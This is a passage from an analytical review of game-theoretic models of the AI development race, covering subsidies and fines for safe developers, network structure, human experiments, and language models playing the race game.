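If β*g* is large, *x* is practically equal to *z*, so almost no uncommitted developers are safe. With *z* = 0.1, *p_r* = 0.5 and averaged payoffs, 0.3% of the uncommitted developers are safe at β = 0.1 and 29% at β = 0.01. All of them become safe once β falls below about 0.0043. Cimpeanu and colleagues sum payoffs over 99 opponents and use β = 1, so their β would have to be about 23,000 times smaller to reach this threshold.

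At such a low β, committed developers prevail because they never change strategy, while everyone else copies almost at random. Committed unsafe developers would have the same advantage, so a regulator has little reason to aim for weak selection.

Committed developers can also push a stag hunt past its tipping point. If 10 of 100 developers are committed and half of the others start out safe, the population begins at 55% safe instead of 50%. For *s* = 1.5, safety then takes over when the disaster probability *p_r* is above 0.76 instead of 0.78. This change is too small to show up in simulations that vary *p_r* in steps of 0.05.

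### Paying hubs or speeding them up

A government might support committed developers as well as recruit them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tried two kinds of support in early races on DMS networks. To model funding, they added 10 million to each committed developer's payoff, a thousand times the prize, so that any neighbour comparing itself with that developer would copy it. To model faster development, they added *sB*/*W* with *s* = 2, which is 200. Funding worked better when the risk of disaster was low and speed worked better when it was high, but both gains were very slight.

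Spending ten million may have achieved so little partly because there were so few recipients. Support went to a random 10% of the high-degree developers. If that means 10% of the dozen or so hubs, only one or two of the 1,000 developers received any.

A funded hub's neighbours also receive none of its funding. A developer might have two links, one to a funded hub and one to an unsafe developer with two links of its own. It turns safe when it looks at the hub, but it then earns 52.8 while its unsafe neighbour earns 113.85, so it turns unsafe again the next time it looks at that neighbour. It will be safe about half of the time, however much the hub earns. A developer with five links, four of them to unsafe competitors that earn more than it does, would be safe about a fifth of the time.

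A much smaller payment could have the same effect. The committed hub with 20 unsafe neighbours needs about 78 more per round to match its two-link neighbours. Once two of them are safe, the hub earns 134.4 and is worth copying without the subsidy, provided they stay safe.

The simulations also assume that the hubs accept their role. A profit-seeking hub with 20 neighbours, half of them safe, earns 528 by being safe and 1,138.5 by being unsafe, so it would initially want about 610 per round in compensation. Once 15 neighbours are safe, it earns 774, slightly more than the 765 it would get if everyone including itself were unsafe. It would still earn more in the short run by switching back, so the regulator would need a way to enforce its promise to stay safe.

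### A case where extra enforcement at hubs did nothing

In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) found that stricter enforcement against well-connected agents did not always work. The model is about content moderation, not AI development. It has 240 agents who choose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and a regulator who punishes them based on an unreliable classifier. Itkin multiplied the probability of punishment by 1.8 for "bridges", the agents most important for connecting the network, whenever the classifier marked them as dangerous. He ran each setting 50 times.

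| Network | Radical share of bridges, equal enforcement | With extra enforcement at bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.296 | 0.259 |
| Modular (six communities) | 0.251 | 0.232 |
| Scale-free | 0.334 | 0.336 |

Itkin warns that the meaning of "bridge" varies between rows. In the modular network, bridges are the agents that lie on the most shortest paths between others. In the random and scale-free networks, they are the agents with the most links, which in the scale-free network are the hubs. This design therefore cannot be used to tell whether targeting failed there or the change in definition produced the difference. The definitions matter less in light of a later experiment in the same paper, which found that the two measures nearly coincided in the modular network and that the number of links drove the spread of dangerous content.

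The result is only weak evidence against using committed hubs. Hubs matter in the AI race because others copy them, whereas Itkin's agents learn by trial and error from their own rewards and do not copy each other. If real developers also learn mostly from their own experience, however, a regulator should expect less from targeting hubs than Cimpeanu and colleagues found.

### Paying by neighbourhood

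Research on lattices focuses instead on how to promote cooperation while spending as little as possible. It uses general cooperation games and does not model AI. A 2018 study by Han, Simon Lynch and colleagues compared a global spending rule with a local one, and *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* repeats the comparison but also considers social welfare.

On a grid, 10,000 agents with four neighbours each play Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemma, and each agent copies its highest-earning neighbour. Under the global rule, an institution pays every cooperator an amount θ whenever the number of cooperators in the whole population is below a threshold. Under the local rule, it pays a cooperator θ only if fewer than a set number of that agent's neighbours cooperate. Each run lasted 50 generations, and each result is the average of ten runs.

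The global rule worked only when the threshold was very close to the entire population, so the institution had to keep paying until nearly everyone cooperated. The local rule could work more cheaply, with a threshold of three neighbours. This makes sense given how clusters grow, because a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators does well without help, so paying it wastes money. An equivalent AI policy would support safe developers whose direct competitors cut corners, and stop once those competitors became safe.

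In grid runs with a threshold of three, where defectors earned 1.8 from a cooperator, the cheapest payment θ that got more than 90% of agents to cooperate was about 2.6. The best θ for welfare was 3.0.

That gap is doubtful if the runs used the paper's default settings, in which copying involves no randomness and no money is lost between institution and recipient. Under those settings, changing the payment matters only if it changes which neighbour earns the most. At θ = 2.6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 1 + 2.6 = 3.6, the same as a defector with two (2 × 1.8). The next such tie is at 3.4. From the same start, every payment strictly between 2.6 and 3.4 therefore leads to the same sequence of moves, and to the same welfare because the payments cancel out of it. A payment just above 2.6 should work as well as 3.0 and cost less. The reported difference probably comes from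 the tie at 2.6 or from the random starting patterns.

The well-mixed half of the paper has a different problem. It calculates welfare for the donation game, where a cooperator gives up some payoff to give its partner a larger benefit, but it counts welfare only while both strategies are present. If a reward quickly makes everyone cooperate, the calculation leaves out the welfare that follows. With 100 agents and no waste, a reward that only cancels the cooperators' disadvantage scores about 1.7 times as high as an overwhelming one, even though it leaves the population equally likely to end up cooperating or defecting. These figures cannot be compared with those from the grid.

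In this model, welfare rises without limit as the reward grows if recipients gain more than the institution spends. If they gain less than it spends and selection is weak, every increase in the reward lowers welfare. The unlimited rise cannot happen with a real budget, because it assumes that a company benefits as much from the hundredth million spent on it as from the first.

### Paying those who enforce the rules

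An institution can also support agents who punish or reward others. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* studies this on another grid of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each, and it too is about cooperation in general. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Some cooperators also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, and others do so to reward other cooperators. The institution adds 1 to the payoffs of the types it supports or subtracts 1 from the payoffs of those it penalises. Agents follow the Fermi rule with a β of about 3.3.

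Rewarding plain cooperators did no better than having no institution. Rewarding punishers, alone or together with the agents who give rewards, produced the most cooperation. However, the agents who give rewards did more for welfare than the punishers. Among penalties, only those that included defectors raised cooperation, and penalising the punishers nearly eliminated it.

The finding about plain cooperators may depend on the size of the payment. If the institution adds 1 to a cooperator's payoff in every game, a cooperator who meets another gets 4, but could get 5 by defecting. A reward above 2 would make cooperation the better choice whether the opponent cooperates or defects. The study therefore shows that a small subsidy does more when it goes to enforcers, but not that larger subsidies to ordinary cooperators would fail.

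Even the better policies needed punishments and rewards with large effects. When punishing or rewarding another agent lowered the enforcer's payoff by 0.6 and changed the target's by 1 or less, cooperation died out under every policy. When the target's payoff changed by 3, penalising defectors preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation. Three of the four strategies cooperate, and each strategy started with a quarter of the population, so fewer than 25% of agents were cooperating at the end. The simulations ran for 100,000 steps. If a step is one agent's update, each agent had only about ten chances to change strategy, and cooperation may still have been falling.

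### The same incentive on different structures

*Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) comes closest to testing one incentive on all three structures, though again not for AI. In its donation game, cooperating costs *c* per interaction, and an institution splits an incentive *u* between rewards for cooperators and fines for defectors. Any split raises the payoff of cooperating relative to defecting by *u*, so cooperation spreads when *u* exceeds *c*.

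They calculated that the cheapest incentive is *u* = 2*c*, both in well-mixed populations and on networks where everyone has the same number of links. The reason is fairly simple. The time needed is proportional to 1/(*u* − *c*), and they define cost as the square of spending, added up over time. The institution therefore has to minimise

$$\frac{u^2}{u-c}$$

which is smallest at 2*c*. The network changes how fast cooperation spreads but not the best incentive. The factor of two comes from squaring the cost. If cost were simply the amount spent, the expression would be *u*/(*u* − *c*), which keeps falling as *u* grows, and the cheapest policy would be the largest incentive the institution could afford.

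The best division between rewards and fines depends on how many agents cooperate at the start. If 10% cooperate at first and the target is 90%, rewards alone and fines alone cost the same, and an equal mixture costs 21% less than either. With more cooperators at the start, fines become cheaper than rewards because there are fewer defectors to punish. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on well-mixed populations, grids of 100 agents and scale-free networks, but they varied only the mixture and did not target particular agents.

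Lim and Capraro (2021), in *A Synergy of Institutional Incentives and Networked Structures in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, found that structure can change the size of fine needed. Their trust game has an investor and a trustee, and both earn *r* if the trustee shares the gains. A trustee who keeps everything earns 1, minus an expected fine. In a well-mixed population, full trust requires a fine above 1 − *r*. On a random network where everyone has *k* links, the requirement over much of the range is

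$$\frac{k(1-r)-3r+1}{k+2}$$

With *r* = 0.6 and ten links, the required fine drops from 0.40 in a well-mixed population to 0.27. But structure can also raise the required fine. With *r* = 0.1 and three links, a different condition applies and the fine has to exceed 1.07, compared with 0.90 in a well-mixed population.

The saving depends on how agents copy. Lim and Capraro use a formula for agents who weigh their own strategy against those of all their neighbours. For agents who compare themselves with one random neighbour, as in the AI race, the corresponding formula puts the fine needed to stop investors from betraying each other back at 0.40. This agrees with the earlier result that, under pairwise copying and weak selection, structure has little effect on which strategy is favoured.

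### An experiment for AI developers

None of these studies applies the same reward or fine to AI developers in a well-mixed population, on a lattice and on a scale-free network. Cimpeanu and colleagues cover all three structures, but they vary who is committed to safety rather than everyone's payoffs. The studies of AI fines and rewards use well-mixed populations. The 2018 spending rules, which Han and others later extended to further networks, concern cooperation in general.

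The missing experiment could start from the early race at *p_r* = 0.5, with a fine that every unsafe developer pays for each race in each round. The payoffs already suggest what to expect under strong selection:

| Structure | Expected effect of the fine |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed, half safe at the start | Everyone becomes safe if it exceeds about 30.5 |
| Four-neighbour grid | Safe clusters begin to hold at about 21 and spread clearly above 30.5 |
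| Scale-free network, summed payoffs | A fine of 10 lets a safe hub with 20 followers convert an unsafe hub with up to 33, instead of 24 |

The grid figures come from comparing neighbours along the border of a safe cluster, so finding the exact threshold would require a simulation. The scale-free figure assumes that each hub's neighbours have already copied it.

The same runs should include a reward of equal size. On a grid, rewarding safe developers and fining unsafe ones have the same effect on behaviour, because everyone takes part in four races. On a scale-free network, a reward of 10 per race would let the safe hub convert an unsafe hub with up to 30 followers. With a fine of 10 per race, the limit would be 33, because the total fine grows with the size of the unsafe hub.

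How the regulator charges the fine could matter even more. A flat fine of 30 per company takes 39% of an unsafe developer's income if it has two unsafe competitors, but only 4% if it is a hub with 20. The fine would therefore hardly affect the hubs, which are the developers others copy. Researchers should test flat fines separately from fines per race.

Once the untargeted version is understood, the experiment could give the regulator a fixed budget and compare three ways of spending it: equally on all safe developers, only on safe hubs, or only on safe developers with mostly unsafe neighbours. Each should be tested in populations that start 10%, 50% and 90% safe, with both summed and averaged payoffs. The 10% runs matter most for committed or subsidised hubs, because a safe hub then has few safe neighbours to earn from, and the published simulations never tested that case.

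## How people and language models play the race

A simulated developer keeps to one strategy until it copies another developer, usually one that earns more. Experiments only partly support this assumption. People playing a version of the race react to their opponent's last move, and people in other games copy successful neighbours weakly and inconsistently. Language models can also play the race, but different models play it differently.

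### An AI race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 of them finished. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round both chose SAFE, which moved them one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress. The round payoffs come from the AI race game with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no chance of being found out:

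| | Opponent plays SAFE | Opponent plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

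Both players stop at the same moment, so an unsafe developer saves no time by winning. Over nine rounds, two AS players earn 59 each, and two AU players earn 68 each before the risk is applied. When an AU player meets an AS player, the AU player earns 121.6 before the risk and the AS player earns 5.4. After the risk is applied, two AS players are expected to earn more than two AU players if the maximum risk is above 13%, and AS is risk-dominant above 66%. In a population of only AS and AU players with strong selection and rare mutation, nearly everyone should be unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, and nearly everyone should be safe at 90%.

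People behaved very differently. From the second round on, they chose UNSAFE 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitude to risk to predict their choices. Each participant had first picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Their choice of gamble did not predict how often they played UNSAFE.

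They added the 10% treatment later, after revising their model based on the first results. The revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk, and a simple comparison of averages supports this. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the comparison treats two people in the same race as independent and the groups differed in nationality. In the 10% treatment, 69% of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once the analysis accounts for pairs and nationality, the risk level has no statistically significant effect.

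### What the players responded to

The remaining findings are exploratory, so they suggest hypotheses more than they test them. They come from regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would play UNSAFE. Among players level in the race, the odds of playing UNSAFE were higher if the opponent had just done so, by a factor of 1.8 for participants who had been safe in the previous round and 2.7 for those who had been unsafe. People who opened with UNSAFE were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

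Part of the link with the opponent's move may arise because some pairs were more unsafe than others throughout. The preregistered type of analysis allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, which lowers the two figures to 1.3 and 1.8, and the first is no longer quite significant. This analysis may overcorrect, since two players who provoke each other will also end up as an unsafe pair. The two analyses also give different results for a participant's own last move. In one it made no clear difference, and in the other people tended to switch away from UNSAFE after playing it.

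The experiment's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but its regression supports this only in some situations. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest model gives the effect of a one-step lead:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of UNSAFE for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Participant safe, opponent unsafe | −7% |
| Participant unsafe, opponent safe | +19% |
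| Both unsafe | +23% |

After two safe moves, a player who was a step behind had 34% higher odds of playing UNSAFE than one who was level. After two unsafe moves, the leader was, if anything, more likely to play UNSAFE again. Selection could explain some of this, because players get ahead by playing UNSAFE often. Players may still fear falling behind, but assigning leads at random would test this better.

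Together, these predictors explain little of the variation in people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han expect this for repeated yes-or-no decisions, but it means a simple rule will mispredict many individual moves.

### A model with four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a well-mixed population with two conditional strategies besides AS and AU. Conditionally safe (CS) players start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move, like the conditional strategy in the original race model. "Conditionally antisocial safe" (CAS) players do the same but start with UNSAFE.

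CAS beats AS by playing unsafe once and safe from then on, which keeps it half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one unsafe round carries a 10% risk. Against an AS player, CAS has an expected payoff of about 97, whereas a second AS player would get 59. An equilibrium strategy must do at least as well against itself as any alternative does against it, so AS is never an equilibrium.

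At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies are AU and CAS, and either one leads to unsafe development when everyone uses it. At 90%, only CS is an equilibrium, partly because the loser of a race can have a higher expected payoff than the winner. When CS plays against AU, the CS player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays half a step behind. It gets a payoff of 16.6 with no risk of a setback, while the AU player wins the prize but has an expected payoff of only 11.8.

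This depends on assuming that the losing player does not face the risk, as Han and colleagues did for their conditional strategy. If the loser faced it too, CS would earn about 3.3 against AU. This is less than the 6.8 that AU earns against another AU player, so an entirely unsafe population would be stable even at a maximum risk of 90%.

With 100 players, a selection intensity of β = 2 and a mutation rate of μ = 0.02, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost entirely safe play at 90%. This prediction is as far from the human results as the one with only AS and AU. The best fit came at β = 0.01, with μ set in advance to 0.05 to allow for more noise.

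Such a low β makes the good fit less impressive. If β were 0, all four strategies would be equally common on average, and the symmetry between safe and unsafe play would give exactly 50% unsafe moves at every risk level. The human averages of 56% to 64% are not far from that. The model also ranks the treatments in roughly the right order, but three averages cannot show that people use these four strategies.

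The fitted β of 0.01 also does not measure how strongly people copy success, because each participant ran a single race and had no chance to adopt the strategy of someone who had done well in another. The value depends on the unit in which payoffs are expressed. With payoffs in pounds, the same fit has a β of 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with the values from other studies.

The bigger concern with simulations that include only AS and AU is that they leave out conditional play. Suppose that a lead of half a step wins the prize in the 100-step race, as Han and colleagues assume when they discuss retaliation. One unsafe round in 100 adds almost no risk, so a CAS developer would earn about 100 per round against an AS developer, nearly twice the 51 that an AS developer earns against another AS developer. AS would then not be risk-dominant against CAS at any disaster probability. Safety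 would need developers who retaliate in order to spread in the compliance zone, where it is supposed to spread without help.

The same applies to safe clusters on grids and safe hubs on scale-free networks, which Cimpeanu and colleagues tested only against AU. CAS would be a harder opponent. CS developers might resist it, but adding them to a network requires a new modelling choice about whether a developer with four competitors responds to each one separately or adopts one policy towards all of them.

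### Do people copy whoever earns more?

Other experiments test imitation more directly, in games unrelated to AI. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* found a β of 1.20 in its own payoff units and frequent spontaneous switching between strategies.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) tried to reproduce Nowak and May's simulation with people on a 13 × 13 grid and found little support for their copying rule. In simulations of the same game with agents who copy their best neighbour, cooperation ended up either at zero or close to 100%, never at the level seen in people. Over 70% of the participants' moves could count as copying the best neighbour, but with only two possible moves, many would match by chance.

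Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) reanalysed three grid experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*. They describe a behaviour called moody conditional cooperation, in which people respond to how many neighbours cooperated, and the response depends on whether they have just cooperated themselves. They do not respond to how much their neighbours earned.

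In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) then designed an experiment to isolate the role of payoffs. They had 144 people play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds in groups of 16, on 4 × 4 grids with joined edges. Two cooperators earned 5 each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator earned nothing. Participants could see their neighbours' earnings in five of the groups, but only their neighbours' moves in the other four.

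Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to about 30% within ten rounds, whether or not people could see earnings. In a regression, people who earned as much as their neighbours changed moves about 29% of the time in both conditions. Those who earned 10 points less than their neighbours changed moves about 35% of the time when earnings were hidden and 44% of the time when they were visible.

People seem to respond to the success of others, and more strongly when the gap is larger. Grujić and Lenaerts take this as support for rules like the Fermi rule, though they add that a large gap may simply provoke an emotional reaction. Their statistics treat all 7,200 moves as independent, but the moves came from only nine groups, so the result is less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

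Habit influenced players more than their neighbours' behaviour did. Having just cooperated raised the probability of cooperating again by 35 percentage points, whereas each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3. In the AI race, where each player had a single opponent, the opponent's last move mattered most. People may find it easier to respond to one competitor than to four at once.

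Dividing all payoffs by what two safe or cooperating players earn puts the β values on a roughly common scale. The last row uses the slope of the switching regression as a proxy for β.

| Source | β | Payoff when everyone is safe or cooperates | β on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cimpeanu and colleagues, early race on a grid | 1 | 204 (four opponents) | 204 |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, first setting | 2 | 59 | 118 |
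| Han and colleagues, early race | 0.1 | 51 | 5 |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, best fit | 0.01 | 59 | 0.6 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, visible earnings | 0.064 | 20 (four neighbours) | 1.3 |

The two figures for selection intensity in people are close to 1, although neither is a clean measurement. The simulations of the early race on a grid use a value more than a hundred times higher. If their agents copied each other as noisily as people do, the sharp boundaries between zones would become gradual transitions.

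### Do networks help people cooperate?

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reports that people changed their strategies in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or kept changing, and not in the way the most popular models assume. The comparison matters because, if structure protects cooperation, people with fixed neighbours should cooperate more. The data came from 400 people on 4 × 4 grids. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and ten had their positions reshuffled after every round.

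In 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found that cooperation did not increase on either a lattice or a heterogeneous network, in which some people had many more links than others. This result directly challenges the simulated advantage of scale-free networks.

Two years later, David Rand and colleagues reported that a fixed network can keep cooperation going if the benefit of cooperating, divided by its cost, is greater than the number of neighbours. For a general two-player game, the ratio is

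$$\frac{R+T-P-S}{P+T-R-S}$$

where *R* is the payoff of each of two cooperators and *P* that of each of two defectors. A defector who meets a cooperator gets *T*, and the cooperator gets *S*. The condition is the same as the one for death-birth updating with weak selection.

Grujić and Lenaerts argue that low benefits in the 2012 experiment do not explain why the two findings differ, because by their calculation that game met the condition. Their own game also met it, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, but cooperation was between 30% and 40%, below the 45% to 60% they expected.

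Both findings can still hold if the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Grujić and Lenaerts suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin, and a ratio of 5 is only just above 4. On a heterogeneous network, a ratio high enough for most people is still too low for the hubs, because someone with ten links would need a ratio above 10. Hubs also lose their special influence if people pay little attention to earnings. In the simulations, others copy a hub because it earns so much, but a moody conditional cooperator would treat it like any other neighbour.

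The same ratio roughly indicates how much a grid could help in the AI race. In the early worked example, where the disaster probability is 0.5, the ratio is only 1.4, which is too low even for a network with two neighbours per player. With *s* = 1.5, the ratio passes 4 when the disaster probability is about 0.70. Above 0.78, safety is risk-dominant without any network, so a four-neighbour grid might help people only in the narrow range between about 0.70 and 0.78.

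Fernández Domingos and Han's race would suit such a test. With only AS and AU and a maximum risk of 60%, its ratio is 6.6, which is above four. Some groups could play on a fixed grid and others with changing neighbours, and only some participants would see their neighbours' earnings.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) compared how seven language models and 340 of the human participants played the race. In each round, a model received a description of the state of the race and had to answer with a move, and a separate program calculated the results. Each model played against copies of itself.

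Before interpreting any moves, Pham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can follow the game. They put 41 questions about it, in several wordings, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and collected 685 answers:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score the end of a race | 53% |
| Work out the current state from the history | 37% |
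| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A model can therefore get the rules of the race right and still lose track of who is ahead. But Qwen is not one of the seven models compared with people, so the audit does not show whether those models could follow the game. Most of them are probably better at arithmetic than a model of Qwen's size.

The moves also changed when the game was presented differently but stayed the same underneath. Adding a correct table of the immediate consequences of each choice to the prompt raised unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, Qwen played the same game under eight cover stories. It never chose UNSAFE in the technology story, but did so up to about a third of the time in others. Qwen had failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves there cannot be interpreted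 as strategy.

The seven models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano and 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 to between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People were at 56% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk:

| Player | Unsafe at 10% | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |
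| Four-strategy model, β = 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in practically every round at the lowest risk and practically never at the highest. It was unsafe in 33% of rounds on average, which implies that it was almost always safe at a risk of 60% too. Two identical players earn the most by playing this way. Two unsafe players earn 61.2 each at a risk of 10%, slightly more than the 59 for two safe players, but only 27.2 at 60%. Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, which makes this easy to achieve, so the result does not show what it would do against an unsafe competitor.

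A model's average can also be close to the human one even though its play is less varied. Pham and colleagues grouped the players' opening moves and positions into eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5-nano played one of three in 95% of cases. In a separate grouping of the human participants, half were aggressive starters who tended to reciprocate, 39% were cautious starters, and only 6% mostly repeated their own previous move. The groups overlap considerably, but they are consistent with few people playing AS or AU.

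The models also lacked the human tendency to respond to the opponent's last move, with the possible exception of Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the level of risk. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, but among people, attitude to risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

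Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady increase in danger that Han and colleagues derived for larger races. However, adding players also changes the round payoffs and lengthens the prompt, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of players.

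For these reasons, Pham and colleagues do not offer the models as replacements for human participants. A model may match people's average without following the same rule, and a different prompt may change its moves. Their results describe particular models and instructions, but they are still useful if companies let such models make decisions in real competition.

### Language models as regulators

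Language models have also played the regulation game of Alalawi and colleagues, which has a user, a developer and a regulator. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues ran it in April 2025 for *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models that are now old. In each game, the same model played all three roles.

In single-round games, the two language models reacted in opposite ways when users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. With GPT-4o, users became more trusting, developers safer and regulators stricter, even when enforcement was expensive. With Mistral Large, users refused to adopt AI, and both developers and regulators stopped cooperating. The evolutionary model predicts cooperation when enforcement is cheap and its collapse when enforcement is expensive, so GPT-4o matched it only in the first case and Mistral Large only in the second.

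Repeating the game for ten rounds also changed the results. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began cooperatively and then became less so, while cooperation among those played by Mistral Large dipped and recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs they are given and attitudes to regulation absorbed from their training data. They compare choosing a model to choosing a sample of people for an experiment. A policy that works in a simulation with one model should therefore at least be tried with several others, and with differently worded prompts.

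## From simulated developers to real ones

The simulations show when safe development spreads among programmed agents. Anyone who uses them to recommend a fine or a subsidy for real companies needs a further argument:

1. The payoffs in the game resemble those of real developers.
2. Developers change their safety policies by copying competitors that earn more.
3. There are many developers.
4. Researchers know who competes with whom, and each link stands for a separate race, with its own prize, against a competitor worth copying.
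5. These links stay the same while safety spreads.

Therefore, an incentive that makes safety spread in the simulation would make real developers safer.

If one of these premises is false, the incentive might still work, but the simulation gives much less reason to expect it.

### Are the payoffs right?

The game reflects a real trade-off, since precautions take time and money and being first can be worth a great deal. But safety in the game is a yes-or-no choice that always slows a developer down, and a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it.

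Cimpeanu and colleagues chose the yes-or-no version to keep the problem manageable. They expect that conditional or mixed strategies would change little in early races, at least when everyone has the same number of links. The strategy that starts with a single unsafe round appears to be a counterexample, because it wins the whole prize from an always-safe opponent at almost no risk. Full safety would therefore be unstable even in the compliance zone.

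Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a graded choice that avoids this problem. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Because ability varies at random, a small cut in safety only improves a team's odds, so teams can settle on partial safety. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

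$$\frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or full safety if this exceeds 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, ability ranges from 0 to μ, and *e* measures enmity, with 1 meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. Lowering enmity slightly makes every team slightly safer. In the yes-or-no race, by contrast, an incentive does almost nothing until it crosses a threshold, and then it can convert everyone.

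The assumption that safety slows developers down is also doubtful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Such a company can do more safety research without slowing down if it serves fewer customers. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies respond to the lower risk by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%. A developer in the AI race game can't become safer and faster at the same time, so the game could mispredict the effect of a subsidy for safety research.

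The third simplification matters most for policy. When Han and colleagues let competitors share the damage from a disaster, they still left out everyone outside the race. Suppose that a disaster also costs outsiders *h* times the prize, and that each unsafe developer can cause one. In an early race, safety is then better for society as a whole when

$$p_r>\frac{1-1/s}{1+2h}$$

The factor of 2 appears because outsiders face a risk from both developers, who share only one prize. For *s* = 1.5, this boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.11 if a disaster harms outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, and to 0.016 if the harm is ten times as large. The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because developers don't bear this harm and have no reason to respond to it. With the larger harm, nearly the whole innovation zone, where Han and colleagues would leave unsafe developers alone, becomes part of the dilemma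 zone.

Their advice to encourage risk-taking holds up better in late races. At *p_fo* = 0.6 and *p_r* = 0.1, safety becomes the better outcome only if a disaster would cost outsiders at least about 38% of the market's total value during an unsafe race.

The modellers reply that many of the worst failures may hit the developer and its immediate users first. That is a good reason to include private risk, but not to leave out other harm. Fernández Domingos and Han list this omission among the limitations of their experiment. Han, Leibo and colleagues also concede that most models assume the winner takes everything, although open-source and commercial AI systems may continue to coexist.

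That concession could remove much of the early dilemma. If the loser of an early race keeps a quarter of the prize, the disaster probability above which safety is risk-dominant drops from 0.78 to 0.60. It drops to 0.45 if the loser keeps 40%, and the dilemma disappears if the two always split the prize equally.

### Do developers copy whoever earns more?

Copying is a reasonable strategy for a company that can't work out the best safety policy on its own, although experiments show that people have only a weak tendency to copy successful neighbours. The public conduct of AI companies in 2026 looks more like planning and bargaining than copying.

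Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

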